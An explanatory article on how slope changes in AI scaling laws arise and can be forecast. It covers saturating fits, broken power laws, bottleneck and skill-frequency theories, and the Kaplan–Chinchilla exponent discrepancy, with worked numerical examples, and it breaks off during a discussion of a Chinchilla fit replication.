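# Forecasting slope changes in AI scaling laws, and the reporting needed to test such forecasts

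## What a slope change is and what it means to forecast one

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to a set of training runs, relating the resources that went into each AI model to the size of the model's errors. To plan a much larger model, developers train a range of small ones, fit the curve, and use it to estimate how good the larger model should be before paying to train it. The slope is the steepness of the curve. If the curve is about to steepen, the next tenfold increase in computing power will reduce errors by more than the old trend implied, and if it is about to flatten, by less. The change would eventually show up in test scores. Whether researchers can detect it earlier from the fits depends partly on what counts as a change of slope, since several different things look like one on a chart.

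### Loss, compute and the straight line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. For a standard language model, it is about 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model, which has finished only its first long phase of training on text, when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The error on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Lower loss is better. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2.35 to a little under 10%. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share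 it gets right. Most people care more about benchmark scores, but loss changes more smoothly, so the classic scaling laws describe loss.

A power law is a relation of the form y = b·x^(-c). Taking logarithms gives log y = log b − c·log x, so a power law appears on a log-log plot as a straight line with slope −c. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted such lines and found c to be about 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The paper reported no departure from the line at the top of its range, but said that the line must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy, meaning that even a perfect predictor cannot always know the next word.

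### A line that bends with nothing broken

The usual way to allow for this is to add a constant:

L = E + A·C^(-α)

Here C is compute and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute one adds. A curve that levels off at a limit, such as this one or an S-shaped sigmoid, is called a saturating fit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a version with separate terms for model size (N) and training data (D), L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. They interpret the 1.69 as the entropy of natural text. The other two terms are penalties for limited model size and limited training data. If a developer splits every compute budget optimally between N and D, both penalties shrink roughly as C^(-0.15). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same data and got exponents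 of 0.16 and 0.18, depending on the method.

The slope of this curve on a log-log plot follows from a short calculation. The slope at any point is the derivative of log L with respect to log C, which equals (C/L)·(dL/dC). Differentiating the formula gives dL/dC = −α·A·C^(-α-1). Multiplying by C/L leaves −α·A·C^(-α)/L, and since A·C^(-α) is just L − E, the local slope, minus sign dropped, is

α·(L − E)/L

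The slope is the exponent times the share of the loss that lies above the floor. That share shrinks as training improves, so the slope shrinks too.

One example of a scaling law is L = 1.7 + 1.3·x^(-0.15), where x is compute in multiples of a starting budget. These constants are close to those Hoffmann and colleagues found.

| Compute x | Loss L | Part above the floor | Local slope | Straight line through the first two points |
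|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.30 | 0.065 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.65 | 0.042 | 2.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 0.33 | 0.024 | 1.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 1.44 |

The slope falls by more than a third over the first hundredfold increase and keeps falling, even though one equation with fixed constants produced every row and each hundredfold increase halves the part above the floor. Someone who drew a straight line through the first two points would expect 1.84 at x = 10,000, see 2.03, and might conclude that scaling had slowed. At x = 1,000,000 the same line gives 1.44, which is below the floor of 1.7. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) treats the straight line as an approximation that holds only far above the floor. Real runs also show the bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted lines to the first, middle and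 last thirds of their best runs, the lines gave different predictions.

Built-in curvature can also steepen a line. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the power law as the middle part of a longer curve, with a plateau at the small end where a model has too little data to do better than a best guess. A fit that starts on that plateau will get steeper where the plateau ends.

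The excess loss, L − E, does stay straight, but checking it for bends requires subtracting the floor E, which nobody observes directly. A small error in the floor can create an apparent break in either direction. Suppose the true curve is the one in the table, and an analyst who has the points at x = 1 and x = 100 assumes a floor of 1.8. The curve through those two points then misses the true loss at x = 10 by only 0.007 nats, which noise between runs can easily hide. But when the analyst subtracts 1.8 from the true losses, the slope of the excess appears to rise from 0.17 over the first hundredfold to 0.19 over the next. With an assumed floor of 1.6, it appears to fall from 0.14 to 0.12.

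This happens in practice. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia family of public models, leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), fitting the same runs with one exponent gave a floor of 1.04, while fitting them with two gave 0.11. The one-exponent curve was also too low at small scales and too high at large ones. Errors with this pattern suggest that the formula is wrong, since noise alone would scatter them on both sides of the curve at every scale.

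### Breaks, jumps and rulers

A break is a point where the slope changes in a way that the earlier curve did not imply. In the example above, a break would be a change in the exponent, 0.15, or in the floor.

New methods can cause a slope change. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most new compute into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the data penalty then shrinks only as C^(-0.076). As compute grows, that penalty dominates, and the excess loss falls with half the exponent that a balanced split would give. A developer who switches from Kaplan's recipe to a balanced split therefore moves onto a steeper line. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a matching result for compute efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs for the same loss. Above roughly 10^23 FLOP,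 the efficiency gain from this switch is close to a power law in compute.

Many improvements are simpler than that and save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which produces a one-off jump in level. If a new method makes each operation worth ten old ones, the excess loss in the example drops by 29% at once and then falls with the same exponent as before. This jump can look like a slope change when old and new models are plotted together. A line from an old-method model at x = 1 to a new-method model at x = 100 has an apparent exponent of 0.225, although both methods have an exponent of 0.15. Extending that line assumes another tenfold saving with every further hundredfold increase in compute.

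A comparison at a single compute budget cannot show whether an improvement is a one-time jump or a steeper slope. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. That result alone is consistent with either a jump or a steeper slope. The difference matters a great deal for long forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, notes that its projections are much more sensitive to the rate of doubling than to constant factors. It also notes that the training of models as agents in 2024 and 2025 might have been a one-time boost or the start of a faster trend, and leans towards the faster trend.

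Finally, an apparent slope change can come from the choice of what to measure or how to plot it. On the horizontal axis, when Barkeshli and colleagues counted all parameters in their small models, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate with compute. When they left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers), model size seemed to grow almost twice as fast as data on the logarithmic scale. On the vertical axis, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a score with a pass mark can change abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth, and that a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the loss still improves. Benchmark scores also have no natural unit, so a move from 40% to 50% need not be the same gain as one from 85% to 95%. Even when a quantity has a natural unit, the shape of its curve depends on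 the scale of the axis. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but curves upwards on an ordinary one. A bend that disappears under a reasonable change of axis is weak evidence of a change in the models.

### Slope against scale and slope against time

Everything so far concerned slope against scale: how much improvement a given multiple of compute buys. News about AI "speeding up" or "hitting a wall" usually concerns slope against calendar time, and the two can part company. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write out the link for METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time:

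growth per year = (slope against compute) × (yearly growth of compute + yearly growth of compute efficiency)

All the growth rates are logarithmic. Almost the only assumption behind the equation is that better methods act like extra compute. The first factor is a property of the scaling relation, while the terms in the second bracket depend on budgets, chip supply and research.

Progress per year can therefore slow while the scaling law stays the same, if compute grows more slowly. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. In the worked example, that rate removes about 21% of the excess loss each year. At 2.5× a year, the growth rate of the computing power of newly sold AI chips, it would remove 13%. There are reasons to expect compute growth to slow somewhat. Epoch AI estimates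 that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs will reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips. But the leading companies have been growing their compute faster than the world total, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a much larger share.

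Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiments, which themselves need compute, drive the improvement in methods. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, their model moves the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033, even though the relation between compute and the time horizon has no break. The model assumes that AI researchers couldn't speed up progress without more compute. It also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that this growth had sped up. The link between the two slopes still holds, but it is less certain that halving one would exactly halve the other.

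In the opposite case, which has already occurred, the slope against time changes while compute keeps growing at the same rate. Training compute stayed on its 5× trend after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. But the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The cause must be better methods, a different return on compute, or resources that a count of training compute leaves out, such as the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer.

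### What counts as anticipating a break

A forecaster has anticipated a break if they used only data from before it to forecast its direction (steeper or flatter), location (a level of compute or a date) and size (the new slope), and the forecast then predicted the later points better than an extension of the old trend did. The extension has to keep any curvature the old trend already had. Otherwise, anyone with a saturating fit could claim to have foreseen a slowdown that was already part of the fitted curve.

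Epoch AI scored its candidate curves, including a straight line, in roughly this way, fitting each one to early data and calculating its error on later releases. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures. This is good evidence that a break happened, but no evidence that anyone could have forecast it, since nobody could have drawn the reasoning line before reasoning models existed.

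Kaplan and colleagues made an early forecast of a slope change in their 2020 paper, after noticing that two of their fits conflicted. Under their recipe, training data grew so slowly with compute that the loss of a data-limited model could fall only as about C^(-0.03), while their main trend fell as C^(-0.050). The two lines crossed at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9×10^23 FLOP, at a loss near 1.7 nats, and Kaplan's team expected the main trend to fail there or earlier. The forecast gave the direction, location and rough size of the change. The location was vague, though, because they allowed an error of a factor of ten either way, a range that takes almost three years to cross if compute grows 5× a year. No clean test followed. Chinchilla used about two-thirds of the compute at the predicted crossing, but its recipe supplied far more data, which removed the shortage behind the forecast.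 A slope forecast therefore has to state which training methods it assumes.

The forecast also has to concern a break large enough to detect. If the exponent in the worked example dropped from 0.15 to 0.10 at x = 100, the loss at x = 1,000 would be 2.22 instead of 2.16, a gap of 0.06 nats that a careful developer could detect. If the exponent dropped only to 0.14, the gap would be 0.01 nats, about the same as the analyst with the wrong floor would find with no break.

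## What theory says about breaks that lie beyond the data

A fit can forecast a break only if its equation can represent a change of slope, which some equations cannot do. Five families of curve are in common use. In each, y is the loss or error rate and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute, data or model size.

### The curves in use

The first two, the plain power law y = b·x^(-c) and the power law with a floor E, appeared in the previous section. The third, the shifted power law, is y = E + b·(x + s)^(-c). It stays nearly flat while x is far below s and falls as a power law once x is far above s, so s marks the scale at which models begin to beat random guessing.

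Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, built a fourth form that has both a floor and a chance level y₀, the error of random guessing:

(y − E)/(y₀ − y)^k = b·x^(-c)

The equation starts from a weighted average of y₀ and E, in which the weight on y₀ shrinks as x grows, and adds the constant k. When k = 0, it is the power law with a floor. When k is above zero, the curve leaves the chance level slowly and ends as a power law that approaches the floor.

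The fifth family is the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, adapted from curves common in astrophysics:

y = a + b·x^(-c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(-cᵢ·fᵢ), with i running from 1 to n

- n is the number of breaks.
- a is the floor, the same quantity as E above.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is the slope of the first segment. It is zero if the curve starts at chance level.
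- dᵢ is the scale at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change of slope at break i, so the slope after the first break is c₀ + c₁.
- fᵢ is the width of the break. A value near zero gives a sharp corner, and a large value spreads the bend over several orders of magnitude.

When x is far below d, the bracket is almost 1, so it has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), and raising it to the power −c·f gives (x/d)^(-c). The width f cancels out, and the slope grows by c.

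Caballero and colleagues used derivatives to find which shapes each family can take. For the plain power law, the first derivative is −b·c·x^(-c-1), which is always negative, and the second is b·c·(c+1)·x^(-c-2), which is always positive. The error therefore always falls, but at a slowing rate. Adding a floor changes neither derivative, and the shift only replaces x with x + s, so on ordinary axes none of these three curves can have an inflection, where a fall that was getting faster begins to slow. The fourth form can have one, for example at an error of 0.625 when the floor is 0.25, the chance level is 0.75, k = 1, b = 1 and c = 2. But it cannot reverse, because its equation gives only one x for each y, and a curve that fell and then rose would pass through the same y twice. The broken law can reverse if c₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than c₀, so it can describe double descent,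 in which larger models temporarily do worse before improving again.

| Curve | Inflection on ordinary axes | Reversal | Slope of the part above the floor, on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | No | No | Constant |
| Power law with floor | No | No | Constant |
| Shifted power law | No | No | Rises once, from zero to c |
| Floor and chance level | Yes | No | Rises once, from zero to c |
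| Broken law | Yes | Yes | Can change any number of times, either way |

The last column matters most for forecasting. The first four curves can describe a model leaving chance level or approaching a floor, but not a change from one nonzero slope to another. Extrapolating with them therefore assumes that no such break lies ahead. The broken law doesn't make that assumption, but it needs three more constants per break. With enough breaks it can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence that a break is real. Predicting held-out larger runs is a better test, and on most tasks the broken law predicted them better than the other four curves did.

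### How much warning a break gives

An analyst can predict a break only if it has already moved the part of the curve that the data cover. In the broken law, one break affects the curve only through the factor (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c·f). The table gives the percentage by which this factor has lowered the curve at various distances from the break when c = 0.3, a very large break that would triple the exponent of 0.15 in the earlier worked example.

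| Scale x | Gradual break (f = 1) | Intermediate (f = 0.5) | Sharp break (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/100 | 0.3% | 0.0015% | under 0.000001% |
| d/10 | 2.8% | 0.15% | 0.00006% |
| d/2 | 11.5% | 3.3% | 0.18% |
| d | 18.8% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| 10d | 51% | 50% | 50% |

At a tenth of the break scale d, the gradual break shifts the curve by 2.8% and the sharp one by less than one part in a million. Far below d, the shift is about c·f·(x/d)^(1/f), so each further tenfold reduction in x divides it by 10 for the gradual break and by 100,000 for the sharp one.

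Even the 2.8% is hard to notice, because a slightly steeper power law nearly fits the lowered values. Suppose a developer has runs at d/1000, d/100 and d/10, the true initial exponent is 0.150, and the gradual break is at d. The break lowers the three values by 0.03%, 0.3% and 2.8%. A plain power law fitted to them has an exponent of 0.156 and misses no point by more than 0.8%. If y is an excess loss of about 0.65 nats, that miss is 0.005 nats, which noise between runs can hide. Yet at x = 10d the fitted line is almost twice as high as the true curve. If the analyst also has to estimate the floor, an estimate that is slightly too low can hide some of the remaining misfit.

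The misfit does have a pattern, with the middle run above the line and the outer two below it. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for such trends before relying on a fit for a larger budget, and many repeated runs could distinguish this one from noise. But the trend would show only the direction of the break. For f = 1 the early effect is about c·x/d, so the data determine the ratio c/d but barely constrain c or d separately. A break twice as large and twice as far away lowers the curve at x = d/10 by 2.9% instead of 2.8%.

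Real curves leave similar room for error. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and found that power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted its errors almost equally well if the error floor could also vary. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the errors beyond a billion examples.

Whole training curves may be a more sensitive check for slope changes than final losses. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rescaling that makes the loss curves of different-sized models line up, and proves that this can work only if the best loss at each compute budget, minus the floor, follows an exact power law. Curves that stop lining up could therefore mean that the slope is changing, or that the developer has split compute badly between model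 size and data. The check also covers only the model sizes already trained.

Caballero and colleagues tested the limit by training small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The curve steepens at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. Even with noiseless points simulated from the fitted curve, they needed points up to the break at 415 to predict the rest.

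### When the bottleneck changes

Since the curve shows so little sign of a coming break, a forecaster needs another reason to expect one. Several theories derive slopes from causes that forecasters can measure separately. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) starts from which resource is scarce and distinguishes two kinds of scaling.

In variance-limited scaling, one resource stays fixed while the other becomes plentiful. For example, as a fixed model is trained on more data, its loss approaches the lowest it can reach. The remaining gap comes from random differences between training samples, whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The gap therefore has an exponent of 1 whatever kind of data is used. A similar argument gives an exponent of 1 for network width when the data are fixed.

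In resolution-limited scaling, the resource being increased is the one that limits performance. Bahri's team picture the model as dividing the space of inputs into small regions and making a separate prediction in each. If the data vary in m independent directions (their intrinsic dimension), halving the width of every region requires 2^m times as many regions. The scaling exponent is therefore proportional to 1/m. The researchers controlled m by using one network to generate training data for another, and found an exponent close to 4/m. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

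The two kinds of scaling occur together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that in linear models, the bottleneck resource always has the resolution-limited exponent and the other resource has an exponent of 1. The slope should therefore break when the bottleneck changes. For example, as a developer adds data to a model of fixed size, the loss first falls at the data-limited rate and then levels off at the model's limit. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says this has limited relevance while developers keep increasing both data and model size, but could matter if data run short.

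To predict where the bottleneck changes, a developer has to measure how the loss depends on each resource while the other is plentiful. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues from the previous section already contains both measurements. Its penalty for limited model size, 406.4/N^0.34, equals its penalty for limited data, 410.7/D^0.28, when N is about 0.97·D^0.82. The two are equal at about 7 billion parameters with 1 trillion training tokens, and at about 330 billion parameters with 100 trillion tokens. Above that model size, the data penalty is larger, and adding parameters does not reduce it.

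*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) derives how such a crossing shifts with the amount of data, D. In its theoretical model, the model size at the crossing grows as D^(1/(s+1)), where s describes how quickly features of the data become rare. If s were 1, a hundredfold increase in data would make that model size ten times larger.

Measured exponents can also show which resource is scarce now. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in a family of chemistry models, and concludes that the models were already large enough and that data had become the main bottleneck. If so, increasing model size alone should soon stop helping.

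### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive the slope from the contents of the training text. They assume a model learns separate skills or facts, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(-(α+1)), the excess loss after n skills is the sum of the losses from the skills not yet learned, which is proportional to n^(-α).

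If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can learn, n, is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. If every skill needs the same number of examples, τ, the last skill learned from D examples has frequency τ/D. Then n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

For a single skill, the model predicts a sudden gain when the dataset reaches τ divided by the skill's frequency. Suppose a skill useful once in 10 million tokens appears at 10 billion tokens, which implies that τ is 1,000 examples. A skill ten times rarer should then appear at 100 billion tokens. The forecaster has to measure the skill's frequency in the training text and estimate τ from skills that models have already learned.

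The average loss, by contrast, should have no break while all the frequencies follow one power law, and its slope should change where they depart from it. If skills beyond some rank become rare more quickly, the exponent should rise once training reaches them. Zhao and Ren treat the extreme case, in which the list of features is finite. The unlearned part of the loss then eventually shrinks exponentially, which is faster than any power law, and the total loss settles at its floor. In principle, a developer could use the training text to forecast such changes before training the model.

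Nobody can yet measure the frequencies well enough. Michaud and colleagues first confirmed the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, where networks learned each subtask suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. They then studied the Pythia language models, whose loss had an exponent of 0.083 for model size, so the frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08. To estimate the real slope, they grouped tokens by which parameters the model would adjust to predict them better, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is compatible with the theory, but it implies a scaling exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, which is far too wide a range for a slope forecast. The groups also cannot include the skills that a larger model would learn next, because they contain only tokens that the smallest Pythia model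 already predicted confidently.

The theory's assumptions about learning are also disputed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, although some build on others. A model could then learn a skill late because it lacks a prerequisite, however common the skill itself is in the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, which adjusts the model after each small random batch of data. If a model instead learns skills one after another at a steady pace, the exponent for training steps is α instead of α/(α+1), which is 0.40 instead of 0.29 when α = 0.4. A new training algorithm could therefore change the slope even if the data stayed the same.

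A more basic disagreement is about whether the data determine the exponent at all. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives exponents from how quickly pattern frequencies fall off, and reports that measured slopes changed as predicted when this rate changed. Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to images strongly affected the data exponent, but merging image categories into broader ones did not.

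*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes the opposite view for language models. It proposes that general features of these models, such as the way they turn scores into probabilities, fix the exponents, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. It puts the compute exponent at one-sixth (0.167), within the range of 0.15 to 0.18 from different fits to the Chinchilla data. If this is right, forecasters should expect better data to produce a one-off jump in level but no lasting change in slope. Training the same range of models on datasets with different frequency patterns would help settle the question.

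### Phases of compute-optimal training

In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) calculate the whole loss curve of a simple linear model. Two numbers describe the problem: how quickly the input's features shrink, and how quickly their influence on the right answer declines. They train the model with SGD on a fresh sample at every step, and choose the best model size for each compute budget.

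The loss is the sum of four terms: the limit set by the model's size, the ordinary progress of learning, the effect of a small model's distorted representation of the features, and noise from the random samples. When the two numbers are 0.7 and 1.2, the learning term falls as r^(-2) after r steps, the noise term as r^(-1.29) and the distortion term as r^(-0.29). The terms that fall fastest matter early, and the slower ones take over later.

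The two numbers determine which terms matter at the best model size, and this divides the possible problems into four main phases with different slopes. In two of them, the model sets the slope and the training algorithm has little or no effect. In the other two, noise from SGD controls the result, so a better algorithm could change the curve. The theory therefore predicts a break when a developer changes the data enough to cross into another phase, or changes the algorithm in a phase where noise matters. To forecast such a break, researchers would have to measure both rates of decline and find out which terms dominate. This is easy in a model built around those two numbers, but for a language model they would first have to find equivalents in the text and the trained network.

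In theory, the slope can also change without a new cause. Paquette and colleagues found that the measured slope approaches its long-run value gradually, and that near a boundary between phases this can take an extremely wide range of scales. The loss in their model has no floor, so subtracting one would not straighten the curve. A developer could see the slope drift over many orders of magnitude without changing the data, model design or algorithm. Their formula predicted this drift well, but a straight-line fit would miss it.

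### Breaks that move

All the causes above involve more than one input, whereas the broken law has only one. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend it to several inputs at once. Leaving out the terms for chance level, overfitting and badly chosen training settings, their law for model size and data is

y = a + K(N, D) + K₁(N) + K₂(D)

The bottleneck terms K₁ and K₂ each depend on one input and give the limit that this input imposes when the other is plentiful. Near the best achievable loss, both terms become simple power laws, and the equation reduces to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

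The loss curve breaks where one bottleneck term becomes larger than the other, as at the crossing calculated above (7 billion parameters for 1 trillion tokens, 330 billion for 100 trillion). Such breaks can only flatten the curve, because the slower-falling term eventually becomes the larger one. They are also wide. Caballero and colleagues show that a sum of two power laws is equivalent to a broken power law whose width depends only on the change in slope. If the slope with model size goes from 0.34 to zero, the width f is 1/0.34, or about 3, and the exponent of the excess loss has already dropped to 0.23 at a tenth of the crossing size. A coming bottleneck therefore gives far more warning than the steepening breaks in the earlier table.

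The joint term, K(N, D), can bend in either direction and as sharply as needed to fit the runs. Its breaks occur where N^u·D^v reaches a fixed value, with u and v estimated from the runs. If u and v are equal, a break at 1 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens moves to 100 million parameters with 1 trillion tokens. More training data therefore moves this break to a smaller model size, whereas it moves the crossing of the bottleneck terms to a larger one. A constant d estimated from a sweep over model size is therefore valid only for the amount of training data used in that sweep.

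This movement can let a developer reach some breaks with less compute. On a plot of model size against data, the break is a line. The developer needs runs near some part of that line, which may take less compute than the part that matters for the next large model. If u and v are equal, every point on the line takes the same training compute, so the choice of point makes no difference. If u is larger, a big model with little data reaches the line with less compute. The developer still needs runs close to the break, however. Caballero and colleagues tested extrapolation on an artificial task that showed no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. They could extrapolate past a break only when some of the fitted runs were near it, even in a simulation without noise.

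### Reading a break and predicting one

Estimating a break from a curve requires no theory, but it requires data that the break has already affected. If the break is sharp, the data must include runs almost at the break. If it is gradual, the runs must be very precise, and even then the break's location and size remain uncertain.

Forecasters can predict a break from much further away when they know its cause, because the evidence comes from a different measurement. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer can measure the model-size penalty with small models and plenty of data, and the data penalty with larger models and little data. The developer can then calculate that the two penalties cross at 330 billion parameters, without training any model near that size. Kaplan and colleagues made their 2020 forecast this way.

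Such a prediction still depends on each trend continuing. If the frequencies of skills depart from their power law at some rank, the data penalty has its own break, which the two sets of small runs would not reveal. The prediction also covers only causes that someone has measured. Developers know the main candidate causes of a flattening because they can count their parameters and data. A steepening is more likely to come from a new training method or a different kind of data, and developers cannot measure a method's effect before it has been invented.

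## Training experiments on loss: real slope changes and false ones

Every forecast of a break starts from a measured slope, which researchers can get wrong. The best-documented case is the exponent for how the best model size grows with training compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.73, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported about 0.5. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model becomes 155 times larger if the exponent is 0.73, but only 32 times larger if it is 0.5.

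Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two laws directly at 10^21 FLOP, where Kaplan's gives an optimal model size of about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gives about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The result showed which law gave the better model size, but not why the exponents differed. Most of Hoffmann's models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Both exponents could therefore have been right, with a real break between the two ranges.

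### Where the 0.73 came from

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. When they recorded a loss early in a run, the learning rate was therefore still high, and a run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss.

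Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation, which is that Kaplan's team left embedding parameters out of its counts of model size and compute. Embeddings make up half the total in a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, but only a tiny share in a very large model. As that share shrinks, the non-embedding count grows faster than the total, so the best model size seems to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

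To test this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate Kaplan's study with 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Without the embeddings, the simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. With all parameters counted, the same constants imply 0.46 or 0.51. They then trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, and got 0.49 with the embeddings and 0.74 without. Their equations also show that, on Kaplan's axis, the exponent starts at about 0.76, rises briefly, and then falls to 0.51 as models grow. An analyst using that axis would see a break that would disappear if every parameter were counted.

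*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) starts from Kaplan's setup and corrects it step by step, using more than 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Its starting exponent is Kaplan's raw 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes an adjustment Kaplan's team made afterwards for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.

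| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Leaving it out of the compute count understated the compute of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Warm-up is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For small models, that was about as long as the ideal run, or longer, so they needed extra data to get past it. As a result, the best choice at small budgets appeared to be a smaller model trained on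 more data, and the best model size appeared to grow quickly with budget. The batch size was also too large for small models, which took only a few hundred steps in their best runs.

Hoffmann's explanation, that the learning-rate schedule was not matched to each run, accounts for little of the gap. Matching the schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.497 without lowering the learning rate during training. Pearce and Song got 0.49 both with a constant learning rate and with several schedules per model.

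Each of the main faults distorted the smallest runs most. If Kaplan's team had kept the same setup and trained ever larger models, the exponent would have fallen gradually towards 0.5, which would have looked like a break.

The false slope also led to Kaplan's forecast of a break near 9×10^23 FLOP, which assumed that data would grow only as about C^0.26. If data grow as C^0.5, the data-limited loss in Kaplan's fits falls as C^(-0.048), almost parallel to the main trend of C^(-0.050). The two lines cross far beyond any practical amount of compute.

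Errors in counting parameters matter much less when the models are large. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, reanalysed Hoffmann's results with different parameter counts and found almost no change. When they deliberately altered the counts, additive and systematic errors changed the results most. Leaving out the embeddings is a systematic error because its relative size shrinks steadily as models grow.

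### A fitting error that moves a predicted break

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Comparing whole training curves gave 0.50, comparing models of different sizes at fixed compute gave 0.49, and fitting a formula with separate penalties for model size and data gave 0.46. Forecasters rely heavily on the formula because it also predicts the loss, but it turned out to contain errors.

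Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. Hoffmann's team had not released the data, so Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of the 400 or more runs from a published scatter plot. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's colour, to within about 0.01. The published constants fitted these runs badly, and new constants gave smaller errors on 90% of them.

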